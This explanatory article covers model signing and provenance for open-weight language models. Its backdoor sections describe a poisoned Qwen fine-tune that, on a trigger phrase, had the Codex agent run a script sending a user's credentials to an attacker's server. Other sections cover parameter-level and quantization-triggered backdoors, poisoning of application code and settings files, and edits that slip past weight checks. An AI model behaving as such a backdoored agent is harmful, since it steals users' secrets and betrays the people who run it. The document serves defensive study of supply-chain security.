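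A signature can't show that a release is current, which is why a rollback attack works. If the publisher signs the model card (the README) along with the weights, recipients know that the card came from the same signer and belongs with this version of the model. Nobody can substitute a more flattering card without invalidating the signature. The card's scores may still be wrong or misleading, because the publisher may have made a mistake in its tests or reported only the best results. Even an accurate score may not apply to the recipient's setup, since a different chat template or a quantized copy can change how the model performs.

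The Coalition for Secure AI accepts that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. It proposes that publishers sign their test scores, which it says would assure recipients that a model scores above a certain threshold. However, the signature would prove only that the publisher reported the score. A score would be more convincing if an independent laboratory ran the test and signed the result for the same digest, which the proposal also allows.

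People who use a model through an online service can't rely on the model's signature unless they trust the operator, because the operator could verify a signed model and still send users' questions to a different one.

### A backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct

A backdoor makes a model behave normally until a particular trigger, such as a phrase, appears in its input. In October 2026 the security company ProjectDiscovery planted one in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and described the results in *How abliterated models can get you pwned*. The company fine-tuned the model on 625 examples, a fifth of which taught it the backdoor. This took about two and a half hours and cost about $8.

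They then connected the model to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which lets a model read files and run commands on a user's computer. When the trigger phrase appeared, the model had Codex download and run a script that sent the project's credentials to a server the researchers had set up.

The backdoor worked on all 50 prompts that contained the trigger, and the model responded correctly to all 50 that didn't. With only 50 tests of each kind, the true rates could be as low as about 94 percent, but someone testing the model on ordinary tasks would have had little reason to suspect a backdoor. In a smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters, 15 altered examples out of 1,500 produced a backdoor that worked 75 to 98 percent of the time over three training runs, while accuracy on normal requests stayed at 99 percent or higher.

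Suppose the Qwen team had signed the original model, and an attacker uploaded the altered copy as the real one. A recipient who checked for the Qwen team's signature would have detected the substitution, because the altered weights wouldn't match the original signature and a new signature would come from the wrong identity.

Help Net Security also reports on BadEngram, an attack in which Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02 percent of a model's parameters. A signature on the original model would expose a change of any size, including this one.

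Now suppose the attacker openly offers the model as a modified version of Qwen and signs it. This is realistic because many people deliberately look for modified models. ProjectDiscovery focuses on "abliterated" models, from which somebody has removed the ability to refuse requests. The Qwen team is unlikely to sign such a version, so recipients have to expect the signature of whoever modified it. If that person also planted the backdoor, the check succeeds and correctly shows that the recipient has the files exactly as the attacker made them.

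If an employee of the original developer planted a backdoor before the official release, the developer's signature would cover the backdoor too, and a copy with the backdoor removed would fail the check. F5 Labs lists hidden fine-tuning by the developer among the risks of open-weight models.

An attacker could also distribute a backdoor without changing Qwen's files. The ProjectDiscovery researchers first trained theirs as an adapter, then merged it into the model. If an attacker instead released the adapter separately and told people to load it on top of the genuine Qwen, a signature check on the Qwen files would succeed. Recipients would have to check the adapter too, and decide whether they trusted its author.

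The backdoored model contained only the web address of the harmful script. Whoever controlled that address could replace the script months later without changing the model, and any signature on the model would remain valid. Requiring a person's approval before Codex runs commands from the model would be a more direct defense. It can work regardless of who signed the weights, although a user who approves every request without reading it would still be at risk.

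Researchers are also looking for ways to find backdoors in the weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes properties that backdoored language models share and presents them as groundwork for a practical scanner. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* reports planting the same backdoor in five major models, with one small fine-tune each. It also discusses triggers based on a general concept instead of a fixed phrase. These are harder to train, but an investigator can't find them by searching for a suspicious string.

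A good scanner would make signatures more useful. If a laboratory scanned the Qwen team's original release and found nothing, anyone with a validly signed copy of that release would know that the result applied to their files, though the result would only be as reliable as the scanner.

### Signing only part of a release

A signature protects only the files on the signed list. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, August 2026) examines what an attacker can do with the other files. It concerns the application code around a model, which prepares the user's question, passes it to the model and may edit the answer before the user sees it. This code often reads its settings from a separate file.

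The researchers altered both the code and the settings file so that the attack worked only when the two were used together, which made it hard to notice by inspecting either one alone. The altered code changed the model's answers after the model had produced them and left the weights unchanged. For safety, the main experiments added only a harmless banner or similar text.

The team tested 15 models, including four closed ones available only through an online service. On six of the seven test sets, the models' accuracy changed by less than two percentage points, so a benchmark would probably not have exposed the attack. The exception was a test of image captions, where the added text itself lowered the score.

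Without any defense, the attack visibly changed the answers in 90 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the model. With partial signing, in which a signature covered items such as the weights but not the code or the settings file, the attack still succeeded in 73 to 82 percent of cases. The researchers concluded that partial signing doesn't block the attack. This was predictable, since a signature can't reveal a change to a file it doesn't cover.

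The fall in the success rate is much harder to explain. Arif and colleagues attribute rates below 100 percent to how answers were formatted and read, and to filtering by the defenses. But checking the signature on unchanged weights doesn't filter anything. Also, for 14 of the 15 models, the success rate under partial signing is exactly two percentage points higher than under a different defense, a scanner that inspects the settings file. For the remaining model, the difference is three points. Separate measurements would normally vary more, so the results are poor evidence that partial signing stops even some attacks.

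According to the paper, signing the entire release and checking it when the model runs would prevent the attack "by construction". The researchers did not measure this, but the reasoning is sound if the attacker alters a release that somebody else has signed, because any change to the code or settings would produce a digest that doesn't match. Signing wouldn't help against a malicious developer who signs their own altered release. Arif and colleagues propose a filter that compares the running code with a trusted digest, and they acknowledge that it has the same limit, since it would accept malicious code if the trusted version was malicious.

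OMS covers nearly the whole model directory by default, which avoids the most obvious form of partial signing, but the application code often comes from someone other than the model's publisher. Developers copy demonstration programs and notebooks from public repositories and connect them to a model they already trust. The researchers uploaded a test application of this kind to Hugging Face and GitHub, and neither site gave a security warning. IBM's signature on Granite doesn't cover a program that someone else wrote to use the model. To protect the application as well, a company has to review the finished version, sign all of it and check that signature when the application runs.

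Chat templates are easier to protect because they usually come with the model. Pillar Security's *From discovery to large scale validation* examines template backdoors across 18 models and four programs for running them, and recommends comparing a model's template with the developer's known-good original. If the developer signed the template with OMS, the library makes this comparison automatically.

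### Should companies check provenance before behavior?

In October 2026, Microsoft and NVIDIA published joint guidance for companies that run open-weight models on their own computers. Help Net Security reports that they advise companies to "establish provenance before behavior" by using a signature to confirm that a model matches the published original before testing what it does. They argue that "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves". If a model has no signature, they advise the company to record its integrity as an open risk.

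The order makes sense because a test result applies only to the files tested. Suppose a company spends a month testing my-model, but its servers then download a different copy from a mirror. The company no longer knows whether its results apply. It could solve this problem without a signature by recording the digests of the copy it tested. A signature also lets it use test results and warnings from other people who have Ana's original release.

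Confirming the source first is especially useful if an altered model still works well. According to the guidance, fine-tuning a model, merging it with another or compressing it can weaken its built-in protections without affecting its performance on tasks. A company that tested only whether the model answered customers' questions correctly could miss the weakened protections.

The two companies don't present signing as a replacement for testing. They also recommend filtering a model's inputs and outputs, restricting access, keeping people involved in oversight, and watching for new problems after deployment. In December, NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench, a set of tools it had developed with Microsoft and other partners for testing models and reducing the risks found. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) reports that a public safety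 index has adopted the companies' list of risks and tests models on harmful and legitimate requests. The legitimate requests help show whether stronger safeguards have made a model less useful.

NVIDIA has an interest in this advice, since it helped develop OMS and signs its own models. The recommendation for unsigned models is also rather weak. Recording a model's integrity as an open risk does not reduce that risk, though it may make someone in the company take responsibility for accepting it.

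Critics of signing worry that it will give people false assurance. A manager who sees that a model is signed may assume that someone has examined it and skip the tests that would have found a problem. People misread the padlock icon in web browsers in a similar way. Google replaced Chrome's padlock in 2023 because many people thought it meant that a site was trustworthy. It meant only that the connection was encrypted, and criminals' sites had it too. Pillar Security similarly warns that download counts and a hub's security badges are not enough to show that a model is safe.

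This is a good argument against vague labels but a weak one against signatures. A hub could display "Signed by Granite.Preview@ibm.com" instead of "Verified", so users would know what the check had established and could judge IBM for themselves. They would also notice an unfamiliar signer more easily. Some users would still treat any label as an endorsement, so companies would need separate rules about which tests a model must pass.

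### Signatures as claims by accountable parties

The approach that the Coalition for Secure AI takes to annotations, in which recipients choose whose claims to trust, also answers the worry about false assurance. Every claim in its scheme, including a plain signature on a model's files, contains the words "as attested by identity A". The claims fall into three groups, which differ in how easily a recipient can test them:

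| Type of claim | Example | Can the recipient test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | This model has this digest | Yes, by hashing the files |
| Provenance | We made this model from these datasets by this process | Rarely, without access to the developer's records |
| Other properties | This model scored 82 percent on this test | Often, by repeating the test |

On this view, signing is still useful when a signed claim turns out to be false, because the recipient knows whom to stop trusting. A valid signature alone would not convince the recipient that a model is safe. They would first need a reason to trust the signer, such as a contract or a good record over several years.

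Losing trust should matter to a company like IBM, whose customers could go elsewhere, but it hardly matters to an anonymous person who can open a new account and sign again the next day. Accountability also depends on someone discovering the false claim, so it is least effective against backdoors. ProjectDiscovery says that if a model were backdoored in this way, "almost nothing you run today would notice". A trusted signer's model could therefore contain a backdoor for years without damaging the signer's reputation.

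A signature becomes more useful after someone discovers a backdoor. Investigators can show that the harmful files carried a particular party's signature, and that nobody added the backdoor later on a mirror. If the signer used Sigstore, they can also search the public log for other models signed by the same account. The signer may reply that somebody stole the account, and investigators can't settle that dispute from the signature.

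The Coalition for Secure AI expects producers with good security to earn more trust and market share, though it offers no evidence that this has happened. It also claims that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability in case of failures", which seems wrong. A signature could help a company show that it wasn't responsible for someone else's altered copy. But if the company's own weights were defective, the signature would be evidence that the company had released them.

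Recipients don't have to trust a signer about everything. A hospital could accept a developer's signature as evidence that it has the right files, but require a test score signed by an independent laboratory before using the model with patients. Neither the hospital nor the laboratory could easily check claims about training data, so the hospital might ask for a contract that makes the developer pay if those claims prove false.

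## Does a signature survive quantization and fine-tuning?

A signature does not survive quantization or fine-tuning, because it covers exact bytes and both processes rewrite the weights. Suppose Ben downloads my-model, which Ana signed, and quantizes it to fit on a laptop. His weight files have new digests, so a check against Ana's model.sig fails. The check would also fail if Ben had planted a backdoor, or if he had only moved the same numbers into another file format. Digests show that two files differ, but not by how much or whether the difference matters.

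Ben can sign his copy himself. Recipients can then confirm that it came from Ben and that nobody has changed it since he signed it, but not that he started from Ana's release and did nothing but quantize it, because he could sign a backdoored copy just as easily. This affects many people. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) notes that people who run models on their own computers typically use quantized copies, which usually come from someone other than the original developer.

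### What goes into a quantized copy

Most of these copies are in GGUF, a format that stores the weights, tokenizer, chat template and settings in a single file. GGUF is the format used by llama.cpp, a free program for running models on ordinary computers.

Publishers usually release weights at 16 bits each. To store them in about 4 bits, llama.cpp divides them into small blocks. In simplified form, it gives each block a scale *s* and each weight *w* a whole number *c* from 0 to 15, so that

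*w* ≈ *s* × *c*.

With a scale of 0.02, a weight of 0.137 becomes 7, which the software later reads back as 0.14. The rounding errors depend on the scale, so llama.cpp searches for the one that minimizes

*error*(*s*) = Σ *aᵢ* (*wᵢ* − *s* · *cᵢ*)²,

where *aᵢ* is the importance of each weight. The importance values can come from a calibration file, which the quantizer makes by running the full model on sample text and collecting statistics.

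To recreate Ben's file exactly, an outsider would therefore need Ana's weights, Ben's calibration file, the precision he chose for each part of the model, and the same version of llama.cpp. The outsider may also need to compile llama.cpp the same way Ben did.

### The 198 most popular repositories

In August 2026, Liu and Tsai took the 200 GGUF repositories with the most downloads on Hugging Face over the previous 30 days. Two had no GGUF weights, which left 198 from 61 publishers. They examined one file from each and looked for the full-precision weights, the version of the quantizing software, the calibration file (if the quantizer had used one), and any record of how the quantizer had compiled the software. None of the 198 repositories had all four.

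No file could have passed on its own, because GGUF has no standard field for the software version or how it was compiled. The researchers also searched all 198 model cards for the missing details. Nineteen gave the llama.cpp version, but none gave the compiler, the type of processor, or the setting that later proved decisive. The original weights and any calibration file were much easier to find. Both were available somewhere for up to 148 repositories, or 111 if the repository itself had to supply the full-precision weights in GGUF.

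Liu and Tsai say that zero under their protocol means quantizers hadn't disclosed enough for an outsider to follow a record and be sure what a mismatch meant, not that nobody can reproduce the files. An outsider can also guess the missing settings and test each combination for a match. This works for at least three of the 198 files, and nobody has measured the rate for the rest.

### Rebuilding eight files

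The researchers then tried to rebuild eight published files from four of the repositories. All four belong to bartowski, a publisher who discloses more than most, including the full-precision weights, the calibration file and the llama.cpp version. The researchers compared only the weights, because llama.cpp writes the calibration file's path on the quantizer's computer into the metadata.

| Published files | Rebuilt from the model card's information | With two more settings, on x86 | With two more settings, on arm64 |
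|---|---|---|---|
| Three Qwen3.5 models, 4-bit | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Three Qwen3.5 models, 8-bit | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 8-bit | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 4-bit | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Total | 1 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

Here x86 means the processor family that Intel and AMD make, and arm64 the one in recent Macs.

The first missing setting was the precision of each part of the model. The card gives only a label such as "Q4_K_M", which suggests 4 bits throughout, but bartowski had kept some parts at 5, 6, 8 or even 32 bits. An outsider can read these precisions from the published file and copy them. The researchers could rebuild none of bartowski's 23 quantized versions of the smallest Qwen3.5 model from the label alone, but they could rebuild all of them after copying the precisions.

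The second was floating-point contraction, in which a processor calculates *a* × *b* + *c* in one step and rounds only at the end, instead of rounding after the multiplication and again after the addition. Suppose the processor keeps three significant digits and has to calculate 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. The product is 5.6088. Rounding it to 5.61 first gives 0.01, but rounding only at the end gives 0.0088. Differences in real calculations are far smaller, but when two scales are almost equally good, such a difference can decide which one llama.cpp picks and so change the stored numbers.

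The method depends on the compiler. The version used for the Qwen3.5 files combined the steps (called contraction) by default on arm64 but not on x86, so two honest people with different computers got different files. Turning contraction off made the arm64 results match the published 4-bit files.

Two of the 8-bit files still didn't match on arm64, each in one part of the model. The affected blocks contained only zeros, which the two kinds of processor store as different bytes with the same value. The older Qwen2.5 file was harder to match because its version of llama.cpp adapts to the exact processor that compiles it. None of the six configurations tested gave a match.

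These results come from a single publisher chosen for good disclosure, so the rate for other publishers could be much lower. The researchers also rebuilt two files that bartowski had made from one of IBM's Granite models, which suggests the method isn't specific to Qwen.

Turning contraction off for everyone would remove most of the problem. In a test on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, this change worsened perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, by 0.06 percent, which was too little to distinguish from chance. A developer proposed the change to llama.cpp in July 2026, but the project had not adopted it by September.

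### Why the calibration file has to come from the quantizer

These matches required Bartowski's own calibration files. For the smallest Qwen3.5 model, Liu and Tsai tried to recreate the file from the same weights, sample text and llama.cpp version. None of the file's 186 sets of values came out identical, although they typically differed by only about 0.005 percent. When they quantized the model with their own file, 141 of its 335 weight tensors (the blocks of numbers that make up a model) no longer matched the published ones.

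The quantizer therefore has to publish the exact calibration file and its digest. This identifies the file used to make the copy but doesn't show that it is harmless. A malicious quantizer could choose a file that makes the rounding worse where that serves their purpose, and anyone rebuilding the copy with the same file would reproduce the damage.

### Would a close match be enough?

Since honest copies can differ slightly, an outsider might accept any copy close to their own. In one comparison between two honest builds, only 0.22 percent of the weights differed, most of them only slightly. When Liu and Tsai altered weights at random, the typical change was about 20 times as large, so a simple statistical test could usually distinguish tampering from rounding.

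But the test has to allow for every build the quantizer might have used, so some tampering can go undetected. In the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, an attacker could make about two million random changes without being detected. Deliberate changes are even harder to catch. Slight edits to the numbers that represent one word made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and every edit stayed below the test's threshold. The method failed on another prompt, "two plus two equals", but one success is enough to show that a close match can't rule out tampering.

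Checking a random sample of blocks doesn't help much either. If an attacker has altered *m* of a file's *N* blocks, someone who rebuilds *k* of them finds at least one altered block with probability of at least

1 − *e*^(−*km*/*N*).

A model with 7 billion parameters has about 27 million blocks. If 100 of them are bad, a 95 percent chance of finding at least one takes about 810,000 checks. If only one is bad, the same chance requires checking 95 percent of the blocks. The person checking would usually have to download the whole original anyway, because an ordinary digest covers the complete file.

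### Four ways to link a copy to its source

| Method | What recipients learn | What they have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild and compare | This copy is exactly what the stated conversion produces | At least one person who rebuilt it honestly |
| Signed record of inputs | What the quantizer claims to have used | The quantizer, unless somebody rebuilds the copy |
| Chain of signatures | Who claims to have made each version, and from what | Everyone who signed a link |
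| Hardware attestation | Which program ran on which inputs | The processor's maker, and the program |

Liu and Tsai recommend combining the first two. Ben would sign a list of everything he used: the digest of the original weights, the precision settings, the calibration file, the tokenizer and other small files, and his llama.cpp build details. Other people would rebuild the copy and publish signed results in a public log, where ordinary users could look them up without rebuilding it themselves. Debian's volunteers already do something similar and can reproduce more than 96 percent of the packages in one recent release. Nesbitt's remedy of two independent builds is more realistic for quantization than for training, because quantizing with llama.cpp needs only an ordinary processor.

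The rebuild starts from full-precision weights in GGUF, which the quantizer has usually converted from the developer's release, so that conversion needs checking too. The researchers repeated it for one Qwen model and got an identical file, which extended the link back to the Qwen team's release.

An exact rebuild proves that the conversion was faithful, but the result may still be unsafe. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack on GGUF models in which the harmful behavior stays hidden at full precision and appears only after quantization. Anyone who honestly quantized such a model would produce a harmful copy, and every rebuild would match it. A developer's tests of the full-precision model could miss the problem, so companies should test the copy they intend to run.

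Hardware attestation is the fallback for conversions that nobody can repeat exactly, which may include popular methods that run on GPUs. An isolated part of the processor runs the conversion and signs a statement identifying the program and the files it converted. Recipients learn that an approved program did the work, but they must trust that the program is sound and the isolation is secure. Liu and Tsai leave this option to future work.

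The original developer can avoid most of these difficulties by quantizing the model and signing the result, since recipients already have to trust the developer. IBM's public code repository *gguf* contains the automated workflows that convert Granite models and lists llama.cpp versions that have worked for many of them. But developers don't offer every version that people want. For example, bartowski's Granite files give some parts of the model more precision than the standard setting does.

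### Chained signatures and the IETF draft

The Coalition for Secure AI wants anyone who changes a model, whether by quantizing, fine-tuning or distilling it, to sign the new version. Ben would check Ana's signature, make and sign his copy, and carry over the claims about Ana's model that he had validated. The next person would do the same with Ben's copy. This "signature chaining" is the second of three maturity levels in the Coalition's scheme. The first is signing files, and the third is keeping detailed records that software can check against a company's rules.

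According to the Coalition for Secure AI, chaining establishes "verifiable relationships" between models. Recipients can verify that Ben claimed to have used Ana's model, but his signature doesn't prove that he did. The chain is most useful if Ana later discovers a fault in her release, because people can look up which signed copies claim to come from it. Ben needs to be careful when carrying over claims about Ana's model, because some stop being true. The license may still apply to his copy, but a test score for the full-precision model may not. If Ana never signed her model, the chain starts with Ben.

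A more detailed proposal, *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), describes a chain of five signed records, for the training data, the weights, the quantized copy, the deployed model and each answer the model gives. Each record includes the digest of the previous one. The proposal is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which accepts such drafts from anyone and hasn't endorsed this one. The March version expired on October 2, though Liu and Tsai cite a revision from August.

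The quantization record would list the digests of the original weights, the quantized file and the quantizing program. It would also give the largest and average error quantization introduced in each layer, and recipients should reject a copy whose errors exceed a set limit. That would catch crude tampering, but an attacker could stay under the limit, as the edit that turned "cold" into "hot" shows.

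Liu and Tsai find two other gaps. The draft doesn't require the calibration file's digest. It also gives the quantizing program's version and digest but not how it was compiled, so someone with a different computer wouldn't know how to build an equivalent one. Both details would be easy to add. The March version's instructions for checking the full chain also mistakenly skip the quantization record, going straight from the deployed model to the original weights.

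### Why fine-tuned models are harder to rebuild

Quantization is a short calculation on existing weights. Fine-tuning trains the model further on new examples, so to reproduce the result, an outsider would need those examples, their order, the training settings, the random numbers the software used and probably the same hardware. Companies often fine-tune on data they can't publish, such as private customer conversations.

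Even with all of this, an exact match would be difficult. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that a model's numerical results can change with the number and type of GPUs and with how many requests they process together. The paper studied models answering questions rather than being trained, but each training step starts from the result of the last, so small differences would probably build up over thousands of steps.

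Adapters are an exception. A common kind leaves the original weights *W* alone and trains two much smaller matrices, *A* and *B*. The software that runs the model then uses

*W′* = *W* + *B* · *A*.

If a fine-tuner distributes the adapter separately, Ana's signature on the original model stays valid, and the fine-tuner needs to sign only the adapter. If the fine-tuner has already merged the two, an outsider who has the original model and the adapter can repeat the merge and compare the result with the distributed model. Either way, recipients know that the adapter accounts for every change, but they still don't know what the adapter does.

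### What comparing weights can show

For most fine-tuned models, the only evidence of their origin is what the uploader wrote. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, report that more than 60 percent of models on Hugging Face name no parent model, and the hub doesn't verify the ones that do. Tools such as Cisco's Model Provenance Kit instead look for traces of a shared origin in the weights. One of its five tests measures the angle between matching sets of weights *u* and *v*:

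cos *θ* = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|).

Fine-tuning moves most weights only slightly, so the value stays close to 1. It is close to 0 for models that different teams trained from scratch, even if their architectures are identical.

Cisco tested the kit on 55 related pairs of models and 56 unrelated pairs. Help Net Security reports that the kit identified every ordinary fine-tuned or quantized copy and correctly treated OpenLLaMA, an independent reproduction of Meta's Llama, as unrelated to Llama 2. It got four pairs wrong, all involving drastic changes such as shrinking a model from 12 layers to 4. The published rates imply that it missed three related pairs and wrongly matched one unrelated pair.

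One false match in 56 is a low rate for a single comparison, but the kit can also search a database of about 150 original models. At that rate, each search would produce two or three false matches. The real figure is probably lower because Cisco deliberately included difficult pairs, but a company should still treat a match as a reason to investigate.

A match also gives no assurance that the changes were harmless. The BadEngram attack changed so few of a model's parameters that the backdoored copy would still look closely related to the original. Weight comparison works on fine-tuned models because it tolerates small changes, which a signature is meant to catch.

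Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can also make matching harder. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports that one earlier method of comparing weights found almost no similarity between a Llama model and a pruned copy, which had parts removed. An uploader can also rewrite the weights without changing the model's answers, for example by reordering the units within a layer. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, found that such rewriting weakened or defeated other weight-based methods but left their own score unchanged. Their method correctly sorted ten public models into three relatives of Llama 2 and seven unrelated ones, a promising result from a very small sample.

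Comparing models' outputs instead of their weights can be misleading, because similar outputs may reflect shared training data rather than copied weights. *TokenPrint* (2026) compared the words that models were most likely to produce in response to 250 prompts. Models trained separately on the same data scored 0.48 for similarity, while models fine-tuned from the same original scored only 0.39.

Merged models, which combine the weights of several others, are a case where comparison can reveal more than a family resemblance. For two parents, a simple merge is

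*W* = *α* · *W*₁ + (1 − *α*) · *W*₂,

so anyone who has samples of all three sets of weights can solve for *α*. On one merge with a published recipe, Bin Adil and Aamir recovered the proportions to within 0.011. An outsider could use this to test an uploader's account of how they made a merged model, even if none of the parents was signed.

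## Which publishers, catalogs and hubs sign models?

NVIDIA signs the models it publishes in its own catalog, and IBM signs its Granite models. On the big hubs, where most people get open-weight models, each publisher decides whether to sign, and there is little evidence that many do.

### NVIDIA's catalog

NGC, NVIDIA's catalog of software for its graphics processors, offers models, containers and other tools, some from outside companies. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, NVIDIA has used OMS to sign all the models it publishes there since March 2025.

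NVIDIA is more cautious in its other documents. The *NGC Catalog User Guide* gives April 2025 as the start date for signing. NVIDIA writes only that it has "started signing models" in an undated description of its security practices, with complete coverage as the "eventual goal". That description may be older. The start date could also apply only to new releases, which would leave some older versions unsigned. Customers should check the version they want.

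NVIDIA signs a model just before publishing it, after training, optimization and packaging. The signature can expose a change made in the catalog or on the way to the customer, but not one an insider made before signing.

To check a model, a customer follows these steps:

1. Look for a "Signed" badge beside the version number on the model's page. NVIDIA's command-line tool shows similar information in a column called "Has Signed Version".
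2. Download the model with one command and its signature, a file called result.sigstore, with another.
3. Download NVIDIA's root certificate.
4. Run the model-signing tool with the model, the signature and the certificate.

Downloading the signature takes a separate command, so people who download only the model can't check it later without going back to NGC. A company that moves models to an isolated network has to remember to bring their signatures too.

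The NVIDIA guide gives two versions of the command for step 4. One specifies a certificate check. The other omits it, so the tool would presumably require a Sigstore identity and stop with an error. That is inconvenient but safe, since the customer wouldn't mistake an error for a successful check.

The guide also prints the root certificate in full, so customers can compare it with the copy they downloaded from the catalog's server. The certificate is valid from March 7, 2025 to February 28, 2055, so customers rarely have to replace their trust anchor. But a large quantum computer could break its elliptic-curve key, so NVIDIA will probably have to replace the certificate well before 2055.

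NVIDIA's commitment covers the models it publishes, including some it didn't make. Its example of a signed model is a 131 GB version of Meta's Llama 3.1. The signature shows that NVIDIA released these files. To conclude that they match Meta's release, the customer has to trust that NVIDIA started from the right weights and described any changes honestly.

NVIDIA is less clear about whether models that outside companies publish in the catalog are signed. In one sentence it refers to all "NVIDIA-hosted" models, which might include them, but elsewhere it says "NVIDIA-published". The badge is a better guide to whether a model is signed than either phrase.

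NVIDIA also calls itself the first major model hub to offer cryptographic signing for the models it hosts. Signing was much easier for its NGC catalog than it would be for a hub like Hugging Face, because NVIDIA controls the release process. It can sign everything under one root certificate, so customers don't have to find out whose signature to expect.

### Containers and agent skills

NVIDIA began signing its container images in July 2023, almost two years before it began signing its models. A container's signature covers the program and any model packed in the container, but not a model that the program downloads after it starts. A customer who has checked the container may therefore still need to check the downloaded model.

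NVIDIA now uses OMS for agent skills as well. A skill is a directory of instructions, scripts and reference files that an AI agent uses for a particular kind of task. The three kinds of product have separate trust anchors:

| Product | Checking tool | Signature | Trust anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container images | Cosign | In the container registry | NVIDIA's public key for containers |
| Models | model-signing | result.sigstore | Root certificate for models |
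| Agent skills | model-signing | skill.oms.sig | Root certificate for agent skills |

For containers, NVIDIA tells users of newer Cosign versions to turn off the check for an entry in Sigstore's public log. NVIDIA apparently doesn't record these signatures there, so outsiders can't search the log for evidence that someone has misused the key.

NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* says that before signing, a publisher should scan the whole directory with a tool called SkillSpector and fix or accept each problem it finds. The publisher then completes a "skill card" describing the skill and signs the exact directory it will release. People can learn more from this review than from a review of model weights, because they can read instructions and scripts. But the publisher may have accepted some of the problems, and NVIDIA states that signing "does not prove a skill is safe". It advises users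 to read the skill card and scan report before turning a skill on.

NVIDIA also recommends rejecting skills that contain unsigned files, unless there is a documented reason to allow them. An extra script could be as dangerous as a change to an existing one.

The certificate for skills is less well protected. Users download it from NVIDIA's public skills repository on GitHub. Someone who took over that repository could replace a skill, its signature and the certificate together, and a new user's signature check would still succeed.

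### Red Hat's plans for packaged models

Red Hat already tells customers to use Cosign to check a container that holds an IBM Granite model. Red Hat's feature request *Implement Model Signing and Security Process* proposes a wider system for signing the models that the company packages for container registries and letting customers check those packages. It leaves checks on running models for later.

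The request shows no completed system and still lists basic questions, such as which signing technology to use and how to automate the process when the model comes from Hugging Face. A Red Hat signature would protect the package once it was signed. Red Hat would still need to confirm that it had downloaded the developer's real files, most directly by checking the developer's own signature.

### Signed commits on Hugging Face

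Hugging Face's own signing feature applies to individual commits, not to whole models. The site labels a commit "Verified" if it could confirm the signature and "Unverified" if it couldn't. Unsigned commits have no label.

Hugging Face's *2024 Security Feature Highlights* presents the feature as a defense against intruders who use a stolen access key and disguise their changes as a colleague's work. Hugging Face also says it wanted to support business customers and give machine-learning benchmarks a cryptographically secure source.

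A signature on the latest commit also covers the weights through their pointer files. But the signer may only have corrected a typo in the README and never looked at the weights, which someone else uploaded.

The signature also stays in the repository's Git history. People who download a model with Hugging Face's usual tool get the files without that history, so they can't check the commit signature on their own computers. An OMS signature is an ordinary file that they can keep with the model.

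Even people who copy the full history may be unable to repeat Hugging Face's check. In the forum thread *Location of Public GPG Keys*, a user reported that Git's verification command gave different results from the website because some contributors' public keys weren't available. GitHub publishes its users' keys at a predictable address, and Hugging Face replied that it had discussed such a feature but had no date for it. Without the keys, users have to trust the hub's badge, although one purpose of a signature is to let them check files without trusting the hub.

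Publishers can put an OMS signature on Hugging Face by uploading it with the other files, as IBM does. Hugging Face's signing instructions cover only commits, and there is no evidence that the site checks OMS signatures or shows who made them. A repository with an impostor's model.sig would look much like one with a genuine signature to someone browsing the site.

### Will NVIDIA bring signing to Hugging Face?

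On September 3, 2026, NVIDIA announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Cornelißen (2026), in *Nvidia kauft Hugging Face, jetzt unterschrieben*, reports that the companies expect to complete the sale in the first half of 2027 if competition authorities approve it.

Huang's (2026) announcement, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, doesn't mention signing, although NVIDIA helped develop OMS and would be a natural company to bring the format to the largest hub. Huang writes that NVIDIA could help improve the site's reliability, safety and model evaluation. He promises that the site will stay open to models from every developer and won't require people to use NVIDIA's hardware.

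NVIDIA couldn't simply repeat on Hugging Face what it does in NGC. Hugging Face has more than 3 million models and 18 million users, and NVIDIA doesn't know who trained most of those models. If NVIDIA signed them all with its own certificate, users could confirm that they had the files the hub meant to send, but not who made the models.

NVIDIA has released more than 500 models on Hugging Face, but its signing commitment mentions only its NGC catalog. If a model's files are the same in both places, NVIDIA could upload the existing signature to Hugging Face.

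### What happened to the Kaggle prototype?

In July 2025, Google's Kaggle looked likely to be the first big hub with automatic signing because it had a prototype. Reports from that month differ on how far the work had progressed. The OpenSSF article on the prototype calls the work an "experiment" but also lists Kaggle among the hubs that had integrated OMS. A few days later, Pearcy (2025) wrote in *OpenSSF Model Signing for Safer AI Supply Chains* that Google was "prototyping" it.

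Neither Google nor OpenSSF appears to have announced a general release since then. The test succeeded, but Kaggle's users may not be able to rely on the feature yet.

The prototype showed that a hub such as Kaggle would need to act as a login provider for Sigstore, so that Sigstore could issue certificates for the hub's accounts. Users could then check a signature on their own computers or in a notebook, a small program that runs on the hub. The notebook is easier but gives weaker protection, because someone who controlled the hub could make it report a false success.

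### How common are signed models?

Nobody seems to have counted how many models on the major hubs have OMS signatures. The older figures count signed commits instead. For *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023), Jiang, Synovic and colleagues copied almost every model repository on Hugging Face in August 2022. Of the 63,182 repositories, 132 (0.21 percent) contained signed commits. Only two organizations whose identity Hugging Face had verified had any repositories with signed commits.

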